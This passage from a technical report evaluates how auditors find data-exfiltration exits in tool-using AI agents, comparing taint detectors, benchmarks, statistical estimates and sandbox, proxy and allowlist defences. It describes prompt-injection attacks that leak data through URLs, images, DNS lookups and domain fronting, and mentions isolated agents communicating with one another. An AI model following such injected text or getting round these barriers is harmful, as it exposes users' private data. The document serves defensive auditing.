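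| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit content propagation | 130 | 122 (94%) | 86 (66%) |
| Implicit control influence | 40 | 37 (93%) | 17 (43%) |
| Asynchronous provenance reuse | 30 | 28 (93%) | 5 (17%) |
| No flow, but the same topic | 14 | 14 (100%) | 9 (64%) |
| No flow, but facts the model may already know | 6 | 1 (17%) | 3 (50%) |
| No flow, other | 180 | 1 (1%) | 94 (52%) |

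NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the sink's text merely shared a topic with the source. That is too few to affect its precision much, but such cases could be common in real use, since a research assistant's report is nearly always about the same subject as the pages it read. If half of the 200 scenarios without a flow had been of this kind, and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, its precision would have dropped to about 65%.

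NeuroTaint normally reports two texts as related when their similarity reaches 0.60, but Cai and colleagues set the threshold at 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If these policies apply to scenarios with no flow, the settings already include part of the answer that NeuroTaint is supposed to find.

The benchmark labels each scenario by its design, regardless of what the agent did in a particular run. When a stronger model ignores the planted text, the scenario still counts as a flow, and a detector that correctly reports nothing is marked as having missed it. This probably explains much of the drop in NeuroTaint's recall to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead of GPT-4.1 mini. Part of the drop could also come from flows that are harder to detect, and the recall score doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

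### Was FIDES a fair opponent?

FIDES decides whether to allow a call, so it can reasonably block a risky one without establishing whether the untrusted text influenced it. Agent TaintBench counts this as a false alarm, so FIDES scores lower for behavior its designers intended.

FIDES's low recall is harder to explain. A system that taints everything after an untrusted source should flag every later sink call in the same session, but FIDES, as tested, missed six of the 15 scenarios in which an exact marker reached the sink. Cai and colleagues say it relies on known paths between labelled tools, which is narrower than tainting the whole context. It raised no alarms on four of the 20 agent frameworks, and those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. This looks more like a problem with connecting FIDES to the frameworks than a limit of the method.

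The two tools performed almost equally on two benchmarks that other researchers built, with F1 scores of 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent and 0.760 each on part of ToolEmu. Those benchmarks measure whether an agent did something unsafe, so they don't test NeuroTaint's particular strength. Still, its large lead comes entirely from a benchmark that its designers built around the three kinds of flow it looks for. An auditor can reasonably conclude that NeuroTaint finds paraphrased and delayed flows that simple path rules miss, but shouldn't expect 93.5% recall elsewhere.

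Cai and colleagues also had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, review the alarms. It removed all 16 false alarms but also wrongly removed eight of the 187 real ones. This is a promising way to reduce the work of checking alarms, but the researchers had instructed the model to treat the benchmark's artificial markers as sensitive data, so its instructions fitted the test closely.

### Looking for data the user did not mean to send

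Lin and colleagues built AgentRaft to test an agent before release for the accidental leaks that a label policy may permit. It uses the graph of sensible tool sequences described earlier to list every path that runs from a source of private data to a sink without visiting the same tool twice.

For each path, AgentRaft writes requests that should make the agent follow it. It takes the main verb and object from each tool's description and fits them into a template, such as "read an email, then send a message based on it." A language model turns the result into a natural request about planted data. In the auditor example, the request would mention only the payment's date and amount. About 94% of the 3,035 requests got the agent to follow the intended path.

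While the agent runs, AgentRaft records the data at the source, at each tool along the way and at the sink. It taints every field that the user didn't ask to share. If a tainted field reaches the sink, three language models vote on whether the sink needed it for the task. For example, sending an email requires the recipient's address, even if the user gave only a name. The models receive the request, the tool's description, the data and the principles of European, Californian and Chinese privacy law. If most of them classify the tainted field as unnecessary, it counts as excess.

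The earlier figure of 57% (347 of 608 paths) is based on this standard. Lin and colleagues used the 6,675 tools they had collected mainly to decide which kinds of agent to build, and tested four agents of their own, all using GPT-5.1. The 57% therefore describes those four agents and is weak evidence about the thousands of tools.

Some of the excess data may never have left the user's own systems. Lin and colleagues labelled 24 sinks by hand. The seven in the data-analysis agent create folders, write files, draw charts or run database queries, so that agent's 52 affected paths involve egress only if someone outside those systems can read the results.

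Lin and colleagues compared the models' vote with their own manual review and report 97% precision and 98% recall. But they sampled only requests that AgentRaft had already flagged for excess data, so the sample excluded any request in which the models had missed every excess field.

The benefit of voting is also hard to reconcile with their figures for one agent. Working alone, the three models wrongly flagged 32, 38 and 42 of the same 94 necessary fields. With 112 errors in total, at least two models must have wrongly flagged the same field in nine or more cases. A majority vote would have flagged all of those fields, but the reported vote flagged only four. Something besides the voting must have differed between the two tests, such as the instructions or the models' answers on a second run.

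AgentRaft is more convincing as a search method. For the office agent, 150 of its requests uncovered 93 of 94 affected paths, while 150 requests that a model wrote without the graph uncovered at most 11. AgentRaft had found all 94 of those paths, so the result shows that it finds them quickly but not how many others it missed.

### A leak through an unlisted sink

Cai and colleagues gave NeuroTaint and FIDES the benchmark's own list of sinks. NeuroTaint's recall of 0.935 therefore measures only how well it traces flows to listed sinks. If an agent's list of sinks is incomplete, overall recall is that figure multiplied by the share of leaks whose sink is on the list, as in the earlier calculation for Android.

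The benchmark's list includes email, calendar events and code execution. Web search and page reading appear only as sources, and the chat window doesn't appear at all. For the office assistant, this list would cover `send_email`, `create_event` and `run_python` but miss `fetch_url`, `web_search` and the chat window. If each of the six sinks carried the same number of leaks, and NeuroTaint traced as well as it did on the benchmark, its recall would be

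$$0.5 \times 0.935 \approx 0.47.$$

Better tracing could raise this to 0.5 at most. Lin and colleagues made the same omission by classifying their office agent's web search and page-reading functions as sources but not as sinks.

In FIDES and CaMeL, the host controls every tool call, so it can block any tool that the owner hasn't classified. This would catch a forgotten tool, but not `fetch_url` if the owner had classified it as a harmless reader, or an image that the chat window loads without calling a tool.

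## How can one tell what an audit missed?

To calculate an audit's recall, the auditor would need a complete list of the real sinks, which is what the audit is meant to produce. The auditor can instead test the audit method on a system whose sinks someone else has already listed, or estimate the number of missed sinks from the audit's own results.

### What agent benchmarks label

A benchmark could provide a system whose sinks are already known, but existing agent benchmarks don't label sinks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that test resistance to hostile instructions, such as AgentDojo, from those that test for unsafe actions or privacy breaches. Cai and colleagues add that an agent can act unsafely even when no untrusted content caused it to, so a label for hostile instructions doesn't determine the label for unsafe actions,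 or vice versa.

| Benchmark | What counts as a positive case |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo | An injected instruction achieves the attacker's goal |
| InjecAgent, ToolEmu | The agent takes an unsafe action |
| AgentDAM | A web-browsing agent uses personal data that its task doesn't need |
| AgentCIScope | Protected information reaches a prohibited recipient |
| Agent TaintBench | Untrusted content reaches or influences a listed sink |

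AgentDojo combines its user tasks and attacker goals into 629 test cases. *AgentXploit* (2026) points out that the benchmark fixes in advance where the attacker's text appears, so it tests whether someone can write a working attack but not whether they can find a weak point.

Agent TaintBench comes closest to taint analysis. Cai and colleagues wrote a common set of templates and adapted them to 20 agent frameworks, with 20 scenarios for each. Half of the scenarios have no flow. In these, the agent may still use both a source and a sink, but no data passes between them. Two of the researchers independently reviewed every scenario before testing any detector. NeuroTaint and FIDES both received the benchmark's list of sinks, so neither had to find any. A detector that identified `web_search` as sending data to another company would get no credit, and its report could count as a false alarm.

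The way a benchmark detects leaks can also hide sinks. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) runs a script after each task to check files, databases and websites for unsafe outcomes, such as a post containing confidential data. It also has a language model judge the agent's behaviour. A web request with a salary in its URL may leave no trace in the places the script checks. *Silent Egress* (2026) avoids this problem by using recorded network traffic to decide whether a leak occurred, regardless of what the agent wrote.

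A literature search in early December 2026 found no benchmark that measures what share of the sinks in an agent's tool suite an auditor finds without being given a list of them. One may exist unpublished or under a name the search didn't cover. The closest match is Cui's collection of 67 real agent projects, but its list of operations contains only those that Cui's own analyser found.

### Planting known sinks

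Without a benchmark, an auditor can have a colleague add sinks to a copy of the tool suite, then count how many of them the audit finds. Software engineers have long used a similar method, mutation testing, inserting faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. *Discovering Flaws in Security-Focused Static Analysis Tools for Android using Systematic Mutation* (Bonett, Kafle and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to tools that search Android apps for data leaks, using a system called μSE.

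μSE inserts a short piece of code that reads private data and sends it to a sink. It places copies at the start of every method in an app, and inside code that Android runs in response to events. It also puts the source in one method and the sink in another, or lengthens the path between them by rebuilding the text one character at a time. The researchers planted 7,584 leaks in seven open-source apps this way. An automatic tester then operated the apps and confirmed that 2,026 of the leaks could really happen. The researchers discarded the rest, since an analyser is right to ignore a leak in code that never runs.

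| Analyser | Planted leaks missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDroid 2.0 | 987 of 2,026 | 48.7% |
| Argus (the later name of Amandroid) | 1,480 of 2,026 | 73.1% |
| DroidSafe | 83 of 2,026 | 4.1% |

These percentages depend on where μSE put the leaks, so they are poor estimates of how many real leaks each tool misses. They also don't measure precision, because an analyser that reported a leak in every method would miss none. Examining the misses was more useful. From the 987 leaks FlowDroid missed, the researchers found 13 flaws that neither its paper nor its documentation mentioned, and an analyst needed at most an hour to isolate each one. One flaw concerned fragments, which are the building blocks of many app screens and were used by more than 90% of the most popular apps. At least 13 research tools had been built on FlowDroid without any mention of this gap. FlowDroid's developers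 accepted a repair, but two later releases still missed leaks in fragments.

μSE mainly tests whether an analyser can trace data. In the example that Bonett and colleagues give, the planted code reads the phone's time zone and writes it to the system log, and they took both operations from FlowDroid's own list. An analyser with a very short sink list could therefore do well. To test the list itself, a colleague would have to plant sinks without looking at what the auditor's method covers. μSE could be adapted for this, since its users can change which operations it plants, according to Ami, Kafle and colleagues (2021), in *μSE*.

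For an agent, the colleague might add a library that reports usage to its maker, a tool that looks up a host name built from its argument, a preview pane that loads images, and a notes folder that outside guests can read. Each planted sink should send only invented data to a server the colleague controls. The colleague should also trigger each one first and confirm that the data arrives, as μSE's tester did, because an audit shouldn't be penalized for missing a sink that doesn't work.

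Suppose the audit finds eight of ten planted sinks and 12 real ones. If the planted sinks were as hard to find as the real ones, the audit's recall is about 80%, and the estimated number of real sinks is

$$\frac{12}{0.8} = 15.$$

That would leave three undiscovered, but ten planted sinks are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 44% to 97%, which corresponds to 12 to 27 real sinks. Even an audit that found all ten planted sinks could be missing up to 26% of similar sinks.

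A larger problem is that people tend to plant sinks they can think of. If all ten planted sinks are tools that send messages, a perfect score doesn't measure how well the audit finds background traffic. The colleague should therefore plant several sinks of each class and report recall for each class separately. An audit that found all five planted senders and one of five background exits would have an average recall of 60%, even though its recall was 100% for senders and 20% for background exits.

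### Comparing two audits

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included most of the fish. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992. Two people inspect the same document or program separately, and the overlap between their lists of defects helps estimate how much each missed.

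Suppose one audit method finds 18 sinks in an agent's tool suite, another finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second method found 12 of the first method's 18, which suggests that it finds two thirds of all sinks. If its 15 are two thirds of the total, the total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{18 \times 15}{12} = 22.5,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers found by each method and $m$ is the number found by both. Together the methods found $18 + 15 - 12 = 21$ different sinks, so the estimate is that they missed one or two.

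The formula has no answer when the lists don't overlap, and it can be biased when the numbers are small. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, tested six versions by simulation and recommended one by the statistician Douglas Chapman:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1)}{m + 1} - 1 = \frac{19 \times 16}{13} - 1 \approx 22.4.$$

The correction makes little difference here. The assumption that the methods are independent is a more serious source of error. Independence means that a sink one method misses is no harder than any other for the second method to find. A table of the results shows where the estimate uses this assumption.

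| | Second method found it | Second method missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First method found it | 12 | 6 |
| First method missed it | 3 | Unknown |

If the methods are independent, the second method's odds of finding a sink are the same in both rows. The top row gives odds of 12 to 6, so the unknown number must be half of 3, or 1.5. El-Emam and Laitenberger measure dependence between the methods with an odds ratio, which is 1 when the methods are independent and higher when they tend to miss the same sinks. With an odds ratio of 4, the unknown number would be 6 instead of 1.5, and the total would be 27. The odds ratio can't be calculated from the two lists alone, because it depends on the unknown number.

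Suppose, as an extreme case, that both methods examine only the tools' source code, and the host application has eight more sinks in its chat window and logs. Neither method can find any of the eight, so the counts would still be 18, 15 and 12, and the estimate would still be 22.5 when the true total is about 30. Two copies of the same method would do even worse, because their lists would match exactly and the estimated number of missed sinks would be zero.

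Methods with no shared design can still miss the same sinks, because some sinks are hard for any method to find. A suite might have 20 ordinary sinks, which each of two methods finds 90% of the time, and ten obscure ones, which each finds 20% of the time. On average, each method would find 20 sinks, and 16.6 of those would be found by both. The estimated total based on that overlap would be about 24 sinks, only slightly more than the 23 or so the methods found between them, although the suite has 30.

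Studies of software inspection have found similar results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from professionals at a NASA centre who had inspected eight documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough to rely on with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, the recommended version was typically 27% too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found underestimates and attributed them to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet. The method may still help with the simpler decision of whether to inspect again. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulation, Chapman's version led to better decisions than the usual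 practice of never inspecting a second time.

Automated tools share blind spots too. *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques* (Ami, Kafle and colleagues, 2021) extended μSE to two more analysers and brought the number of undocumented flaws found to 25. All 25 were present in more than one tool, including tools that share no code.

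Two language models would probably make a poor pair for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Neither study tested models on finding sinks, but an auditor who used two models to read the same tool descriptions should expect them to share mistakes too. For example, both could accept that `fetch_url` only reads data.

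Pairing methods that use different evidence, such as source code search and network traffic recording, is better. If each method tends to find the sinks that the other misses, their lists will overlap less than those of independent methods, and the estimate of missed sinks will tend to be too high. That is the safer error in an egress audit because it leads the auditor to keep looking. If both methods tend to miss the same sinks, the auditor should treat the estimate as a minimum.

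### Counting runs without a leak

An auditor can also run the agent many times and watch for leaks. If the agent leaks in a share $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest leak rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

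After 300 runs without a leak, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. This limit comes from dividing 3 by the number of runs, a shortcut that slightly overstates the exact limit. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, reports exact limits of 13.9% for no errors in 20 cases and 5.4% for none in 54, while the shortcut gives 15% and 5.6%.

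If a company's staff give the assistant 2,000 tasks a day, a limit of 1% still allows for 20 leaks a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) generalises this in a theorem that, for any fixed number of roughly independent trials, there is a rate of harm so low that a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are.

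Runs are often not fully independent. If the 300 runs consist of ten prompts tried 30 times each, they show fairly well how the agent handles those ten prompts. But as a sample of what users might ask, they are closer to ten cases than 300, and the limit for ten is 26%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found this problem when it compared zero and near-zero results published by AI companies. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the difficulty. A "0%" therefore means something different in each case, and no limit can be calculated from one reported without a denominator.

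Attackers also don't choose their prompts at random. If one wording in 10,000 makes the assistant leak, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The 3/n rule therefore works better for accidental leaks, where the auditor can sample ordinary tasks at random. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates related limits for agents attempting multi-step tasks and warns that these limits depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

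The result also covers only the channels the auditor watched. Someone who records tool calls would count an EchoLeak attack as a clean run, because the data left when the chat window loaded an image. Even on a watched channel, the detector can miss leaks. If it catches a share $r$ of them, the limit becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n r}.$$

If a detector catches only half of all leaks, 300 clean runs support an upper limit of 2% on the leak rate, instead of the 1% that a perfect detector would support. One way to estimate $r$, the fraction of leaks the detector catches, is to plant known leaks in some extra runs.

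Clean runs are better evidence that no data leaked than that no sink exists, because a sink can stay open without anyone using it. The marked-input tests described earlier are a better way to check whether a sink exists.

### What a benchmark for sink discovery would need

A benchmark would let auditors measure a method's recall before relying on it. It should use real tool suites, including the host application and the servers behind the tools, because tool descriptions alone would leave out several classes of exit. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, offers a partial model. It uses 24 vulnerabilities that already existed in real apps, 23 of them previously unreported, rather than flaws inserted for the test. The tested agents found 19, or 79% of the known vulnerabilities, but the apps may contain others that neither people nor agents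 have found.

Real suites might contain few examples of the rarer egress sinks, so the designers would need to plant some as well. Mitra and colleagues suggest a way to choose them. They compared the operations in four Android benchmarks with those in about 226,000 real apps to find security-related operations that real apps used but no benchmark did. Designers of an agent benchmark could make the same comparison with the tools in public MCP registries.

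The answer key should list each sink's parameter and possible recipients, and the suite's trusted boundary. To build the key, the designers could test every parameter with marked inputs and record all traffic at the edge of the test network. The recording must not rely on the tools' descriptions or any sink list, or the key would repeat their omissions. The auditors under test should see neither the key nor the recordings.

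Some correct findings will still be missing from the key. When *AgentXploit* tested a system that attacks agent software, the system found eight valid vulnerabilities outside the benchmark's list of targets, and these did not count toward its score. The maintainers of a sink benchmark should check such findings, add the real ones to the key and rescore earlier results.

The test also needs harmless look-alikes, such as a `send_report` tool that only writes to a private folder, or a web request whose address is a constant. Without them, a method could get a perfect score by reporting every parameter of every tool. Look-alikes also make the test more realistic by taking up the auditor's time. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) planted decoys among real vulnerabilities and gave AI agents the same budget they had without decoys. The agents spent about 40% of their effort on the decoys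 and confirmed 39% to 60% fewer real vulnerabilities, depending on the model.

Finally, the designers would have to keep running the benchmark as the tools change. Test cases can stop working. Mitra and colleagues found that ten of DroidBench's apps could not be rebuilt for newer versions of Android. Audit methods can also get worse. Ami and colleagues found that flaws developers had fixed could return in later releases. Auditors should therefore report recall with the versions of both the tool suite and the audit method, and measure it again whenever they update either one.

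## Is it safer to block outbound traffic than to list the exits?

A company can block every outbound connection from its agent except those to destinations on an allowlist. This closes many exits that an audit missed. It does little about data that leaves through a permitted destination, and a useful agent needs several such destinations.

### What happens when the list is wrong

A missing entry is easier to notice in an allowlist than in a sink list, because a task fails and somebody complains, whereas data can leave through an unlisted sink without anyone noticing. According to GitHub, when the firewall around its Copilot coding agent (a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot) blocks a request, the agent's proposed code change carries a warning with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. An auditor can use these warnings to find sinks that nobody had listed.

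Blocking also works when the model has been fooled. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, gives the example of a bug report that asks the agent to run a command that sends the project's latest commit message to an outside server. With internet access off, Codex may still run the command, but the message can't reach the server. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* claims that, with sandboxing, "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". That is too strong, since Anthropic's own documentation calls the same sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary".

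Of the three conditions for theft, Willison (2026) considers outside communication by far the easiest to remove without making an agent much less useful. He also prefers fixed rules to defences that rely on another AI system, which an attacker might also fool. *Silent Egress* (February 2026) found in experiments that network controls worked better than defences in the model's prompt.

### Building the barrier

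Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a sandbox for the shell commands it runs. On Linux, a sandboxed command has no network connection of its own and can reach only a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards permitted connections. The proxy checks the host name in each request against the allowlist, which starts empty, before looking up the server's address. If it looked up the address first, the lookup could leak data, as in SalesBleed, even if the proxy then refused the connection.

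According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex downloads whatever the project needs during a setup phase, and then the agent works offline by default. The system removes any passwords and keys configured for the setup before the agent starts.

The chat window needs its own restrictions because it usually runs in the user's browser. The host application can refuse to load outside images, or use a content security policy to restrict where they come from. MCP servers can now supply small interactive apps for the host to display. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* requires each app to run in an isolated frame and declare every outside address it contacts or loads files from. The app's developer writes that declaration, so an owner who installs an app should review its addresses as new entries on the allowlist.

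These barriers don't cover every tool. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands, not to the page fetcher, web search or MCP servers. The page fetcher may therefore be able to open a site that the sandbox would block. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. GitHub's firewall is on by default, but it doesn't cover MCP servers either. To put everything behind one barrier, the owner has to run the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine. Otherwise the owner still has to work out which tools bypass the barrier, which is much the same job as listing the exits.

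The owner should also test the barrier from inside. Anthropic advises asking Claude to run the test commands, because commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

### The Android precedent

Android researchers had already tried watching a few low-level operations instead of thousands of high-level ones. *Aurasium* (Xu, Saïdi and Anderson, 2012) adds monitoring code to an app before the user installs it. An app could download a file in several ways, from a ready-made web class to a raw network connection, but all of them eventually called `connect` in Android's C library. Each component that uses this library keeps a table of the library functions' addresses. Aurasium replaces these with the addresses of its own checking functions, so it doesn't need a list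 of the 110,000 higher-level methods.

But a request has lost much of its meaning by the time it reaches the C library. When an app sends a text message, the library handles only a stream of bytes addressed to another process. Aurasium has to reconstruct the original request from those bytes before it can check whether the phone number charges a premium rate. For internet connections, it compares the server's numerical address with a blacklist. Neither check establishes whether the data includes the user's contacts. Although Aurasium intercepts requests at a choke point, it doesn't block connections by default, so the blacklist lets through any server that nobody has reported yet.

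TaintDroid also watches only a few exits, usually just the network interface, but the data reaching them is labeled. Enck and colleagues could therefore tell that an app had sent a location, and to which server. However, watching so few exits made TaintDroid more likely to miss an unusual leak. It was one of the four tools that missed the test app by Rasthofer and colleagues, which wrote data to a public file instead of sending it over the network.

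The proxy around a modern agent is more like Aurasium. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it checks the host name but not the content. OpenAI notes that traditional security logs show that a program attempted a connection, but not why. Codex can export the user's prompts, approval decisions and tool results along with the proxy's decisions, which gives an investigator some of the missing context. Still, no label connects a particular email to a particular request, because the data passed through the model in between.

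### From functions to accounts

OpenAI's preset allowlist for software projects has about 70 domains, a short list compared with Android's methods, but each entry lets an agent send data to anyone who can receive it at that domain. The list includes github.com, where anyone can open an account, and google.com. If the google.com entry covers subdomains, as entries in GitHub's firewall do, it also allows the service that hosts Google Forms, through which data left in the Superhuman attack. The default list in Google's Antigravity included webhook.site, a service for receiving requests. An auditor who lists destinations instead of functions therefore also has to check who can have an account on each one.

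A proxy that checks only host names can't distinguish between accounts on the same site. Anthropic warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com can allow exfiltration. It adds that code in the sandbox may reach unlisted sites through domain fronting, in which a connection names a permitted host but the encrypted request inside it is for a different site on the same infrastructure. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic can guard against this. GitHub's firewall also accepts rules for part of a site, such as one project's folder on a package server, which helps where the address includes the account's name.

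Codex can also limit requests to the types that normally retrieve information. This would stop the command in the bug report and most file uploads. It wouldn't stop the salary theft, because a request to retrieve a page includes the page's address, and in that attack the address contains the salary figures.

ChatGPT applies a stricter test to the addresses it opens automatically. It checks whether an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded the exact address. An address with an employee's salary added to it would almost certainly fail, and ChatGPT would then look for another source or ask the user. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites because many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and because a strict list causes so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

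The agent's choice of public pages can still reveal information, as it did when Paul had Claude spell out a name by following links. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing repeat visits to an address within a session, which would make this harder but still allow a limited leak. It also notes that the check protects only features whose developers know about it and use it, so OpenAI still needs a complete list of the features that open addresses.

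### The office assistant behind a proxy

Suppose the company runs the office assistant's host and all seven tools on one isolated machine. The proxy allows traffic to the company's mail, file and calendar servers, the model provider, the search company and a few reference sites. Programs started by `run_python` get no network access. Employees use the chat window in their own browsers.

| Sink | Effect of the proxy | Where data can still go | What else would help |
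|---|---|---|---|
| `run_python` | Closes it | Nowhere, if the isolation holds | Regular tests from inside the sandbox |
| `fetch_url` | Narrows it | The listed sites, and any account on them | Stored copies of pages |
| `web_search` | Leaves it open | The search company | Approval of queries, or removal |
| `send_email` | Leaves it open | Anyone, through the company's mail server | Fixed recipients, or approval |
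| `create_event` | Leaves it open | Outside guests, through the calendar server | Internal guests only |
| Chat window | Leaves it open | Any server, through the employee's browser | No outside images |

Of the five sinks that the first audit missed, the proxy closes one, narrows one and leaves three open. It gives little protection when an audit overlooks a guest list, for example. But it also blocks host-name lookups for unlisted sites and telemetry from the tools' libraries, which an auditor reading tool descriptions would be unlikely to find.

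For example, when the assistant uses the mail or calendar server, the proxy handles a connection between two company machines, which looks harmless. The mail server then delivers the message to any recipient the model specified. Other services can forward data automatically. Slack and similar chat systems open the links in a message to prepare a preview, so if the assistant could post there, the request would come from Slack's servers. Willison (2024) passes on Johann Rehberger's advice that apps posting to Slack can turn these previews off.

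The result would be worse if the page fetcher ran on the model provider's servers, as it does in many commercial products. The company has to allow connections to the provider, and it can't filter what the provider's machines then send. The Record reports that the researchers who found ShadowLeak said it left "no network level evidence" for the business customer.

### Removing tools

The company could remove the tools whose traffic it can't control. ChatGPT has had such an option since June 2026, described in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. It disables the research and agent modes, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and may prevent ordinary replies from displaying images. Web browsing is limited to stored copies of pages. OpenAI says "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network", so an attacker's site has no request to log. The user can still upload files, generate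 images and use memory.

Limiting the office assistant's `fetch_url` to stored copies of pages would close it as an exit while preserving much of its usefulness. The tool would lose access to recent pages and any that the index lacks. For ChatGPT as a whole, The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the trade-off significant, and OpenAI recommends the setting only to people who handle sensitive data. OpenAI lists the lost features but doesn't say how many tasks fail without them.

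An audit is still needed in Lockdown Mode because some connected apps can remain enabled. In company workspaces, administrators decide which ones. OpenAI advises them to judge an app's write actions by who can see the result, and to avoid enabling an action, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. A comment on a support ticket would fail this test if the customer can read the ticket.

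### Separating private data from untrusted content

An agent that has read nothing from strangers can't follow a stranger's instructions. The company could therefore give the web tools to one agent and the private files to another, with no data passing from the file agent to the web agent. Willison argues that people who combine tools from different makers can stay safe only by avoiding having all three conditions at once.

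The mailbox makes this difficult because `read_email` brings in both kinds of content. An assistant that can read and send mail meets all three conditions even without web access. Systems such as FIDES and CaMeL can keep the two kinds apart within one agent, but agents measurably complete fewer tasks with them. Separation also doesn't prevent accidental leaks, which can happen without hostile text.

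### Fixing the recipients

Alternatively, the company could let the assistant send data only to approved recipients. `send_email` could accept only colleagues and known suppliers, and `create_event` could reject outside guests. An attacker who wanted the salary review would then have to get it sent to someone on the approved list and obtain it from that person. The restriction would hinder tasks with new recipients, such as answering a customer's first enquiry, and how much it disrupts work will vary a great deal between offices.

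A message to an approved recipient can still contain an exit, such as the images in Copilot Cowork's emails. Restricting recipients therefore works better if the tool also sends messages as plain text.

Claude Code can tightly restrict which hosts receive passwords and keys. The owner can have it replace each one with a meaningless placeholder inside the sandbox. The proxy swaps in the real value only when a command sends a request to an approved host, so a hostile command that sends the placeholder anywhere else reveals nothing. This works because a program can use a key without reading it. It doesn't work for data the assistant has to read, such as a salary review it is asked to summarise.

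### Asking a person

A person who approves each email can notice a strange recipient or an unexpected list of salaries. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT detects that information learned in a conversation would go to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the agent try another way.

Requiring approval becomes a burden if the agent asks often. In the tests by Kolluri and colleagues, refusing every request would have prevented about half of the tasks that an ordinary agent could complete with approval. People also tire of being asked, and *Silent Egress* argues that they often can't tell whether a request described as a connectivity check is genuine.

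Approval prompts can also fail to catch data leaving. When a sandboxed command in Claude Code needs a new host and the user chooses "Yes", the host stays permitted for the rest of the session. A user who approves a harmless download has therefore also permitted a later request to that host with a contract's text in the URL. Codex uses tools' annotations to determine when to ask for approval, so a search tool correctly annotated as having no side effects might send a confidential query without a prompt.

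To reduce interruptions, Codex can pass approval requests to a second AI agent, which checks them for data exfiltration and other dangers. If the review fails or times out, Codex doesn't take the action. This is quicker than waiting for a person, but it loses the advantage Willison saw in fixed rules, because hostile text might mislead the reviewer too. The reviewer also checks only actions that need approval, so it would not examine a request that the sandbox's rules already permit.
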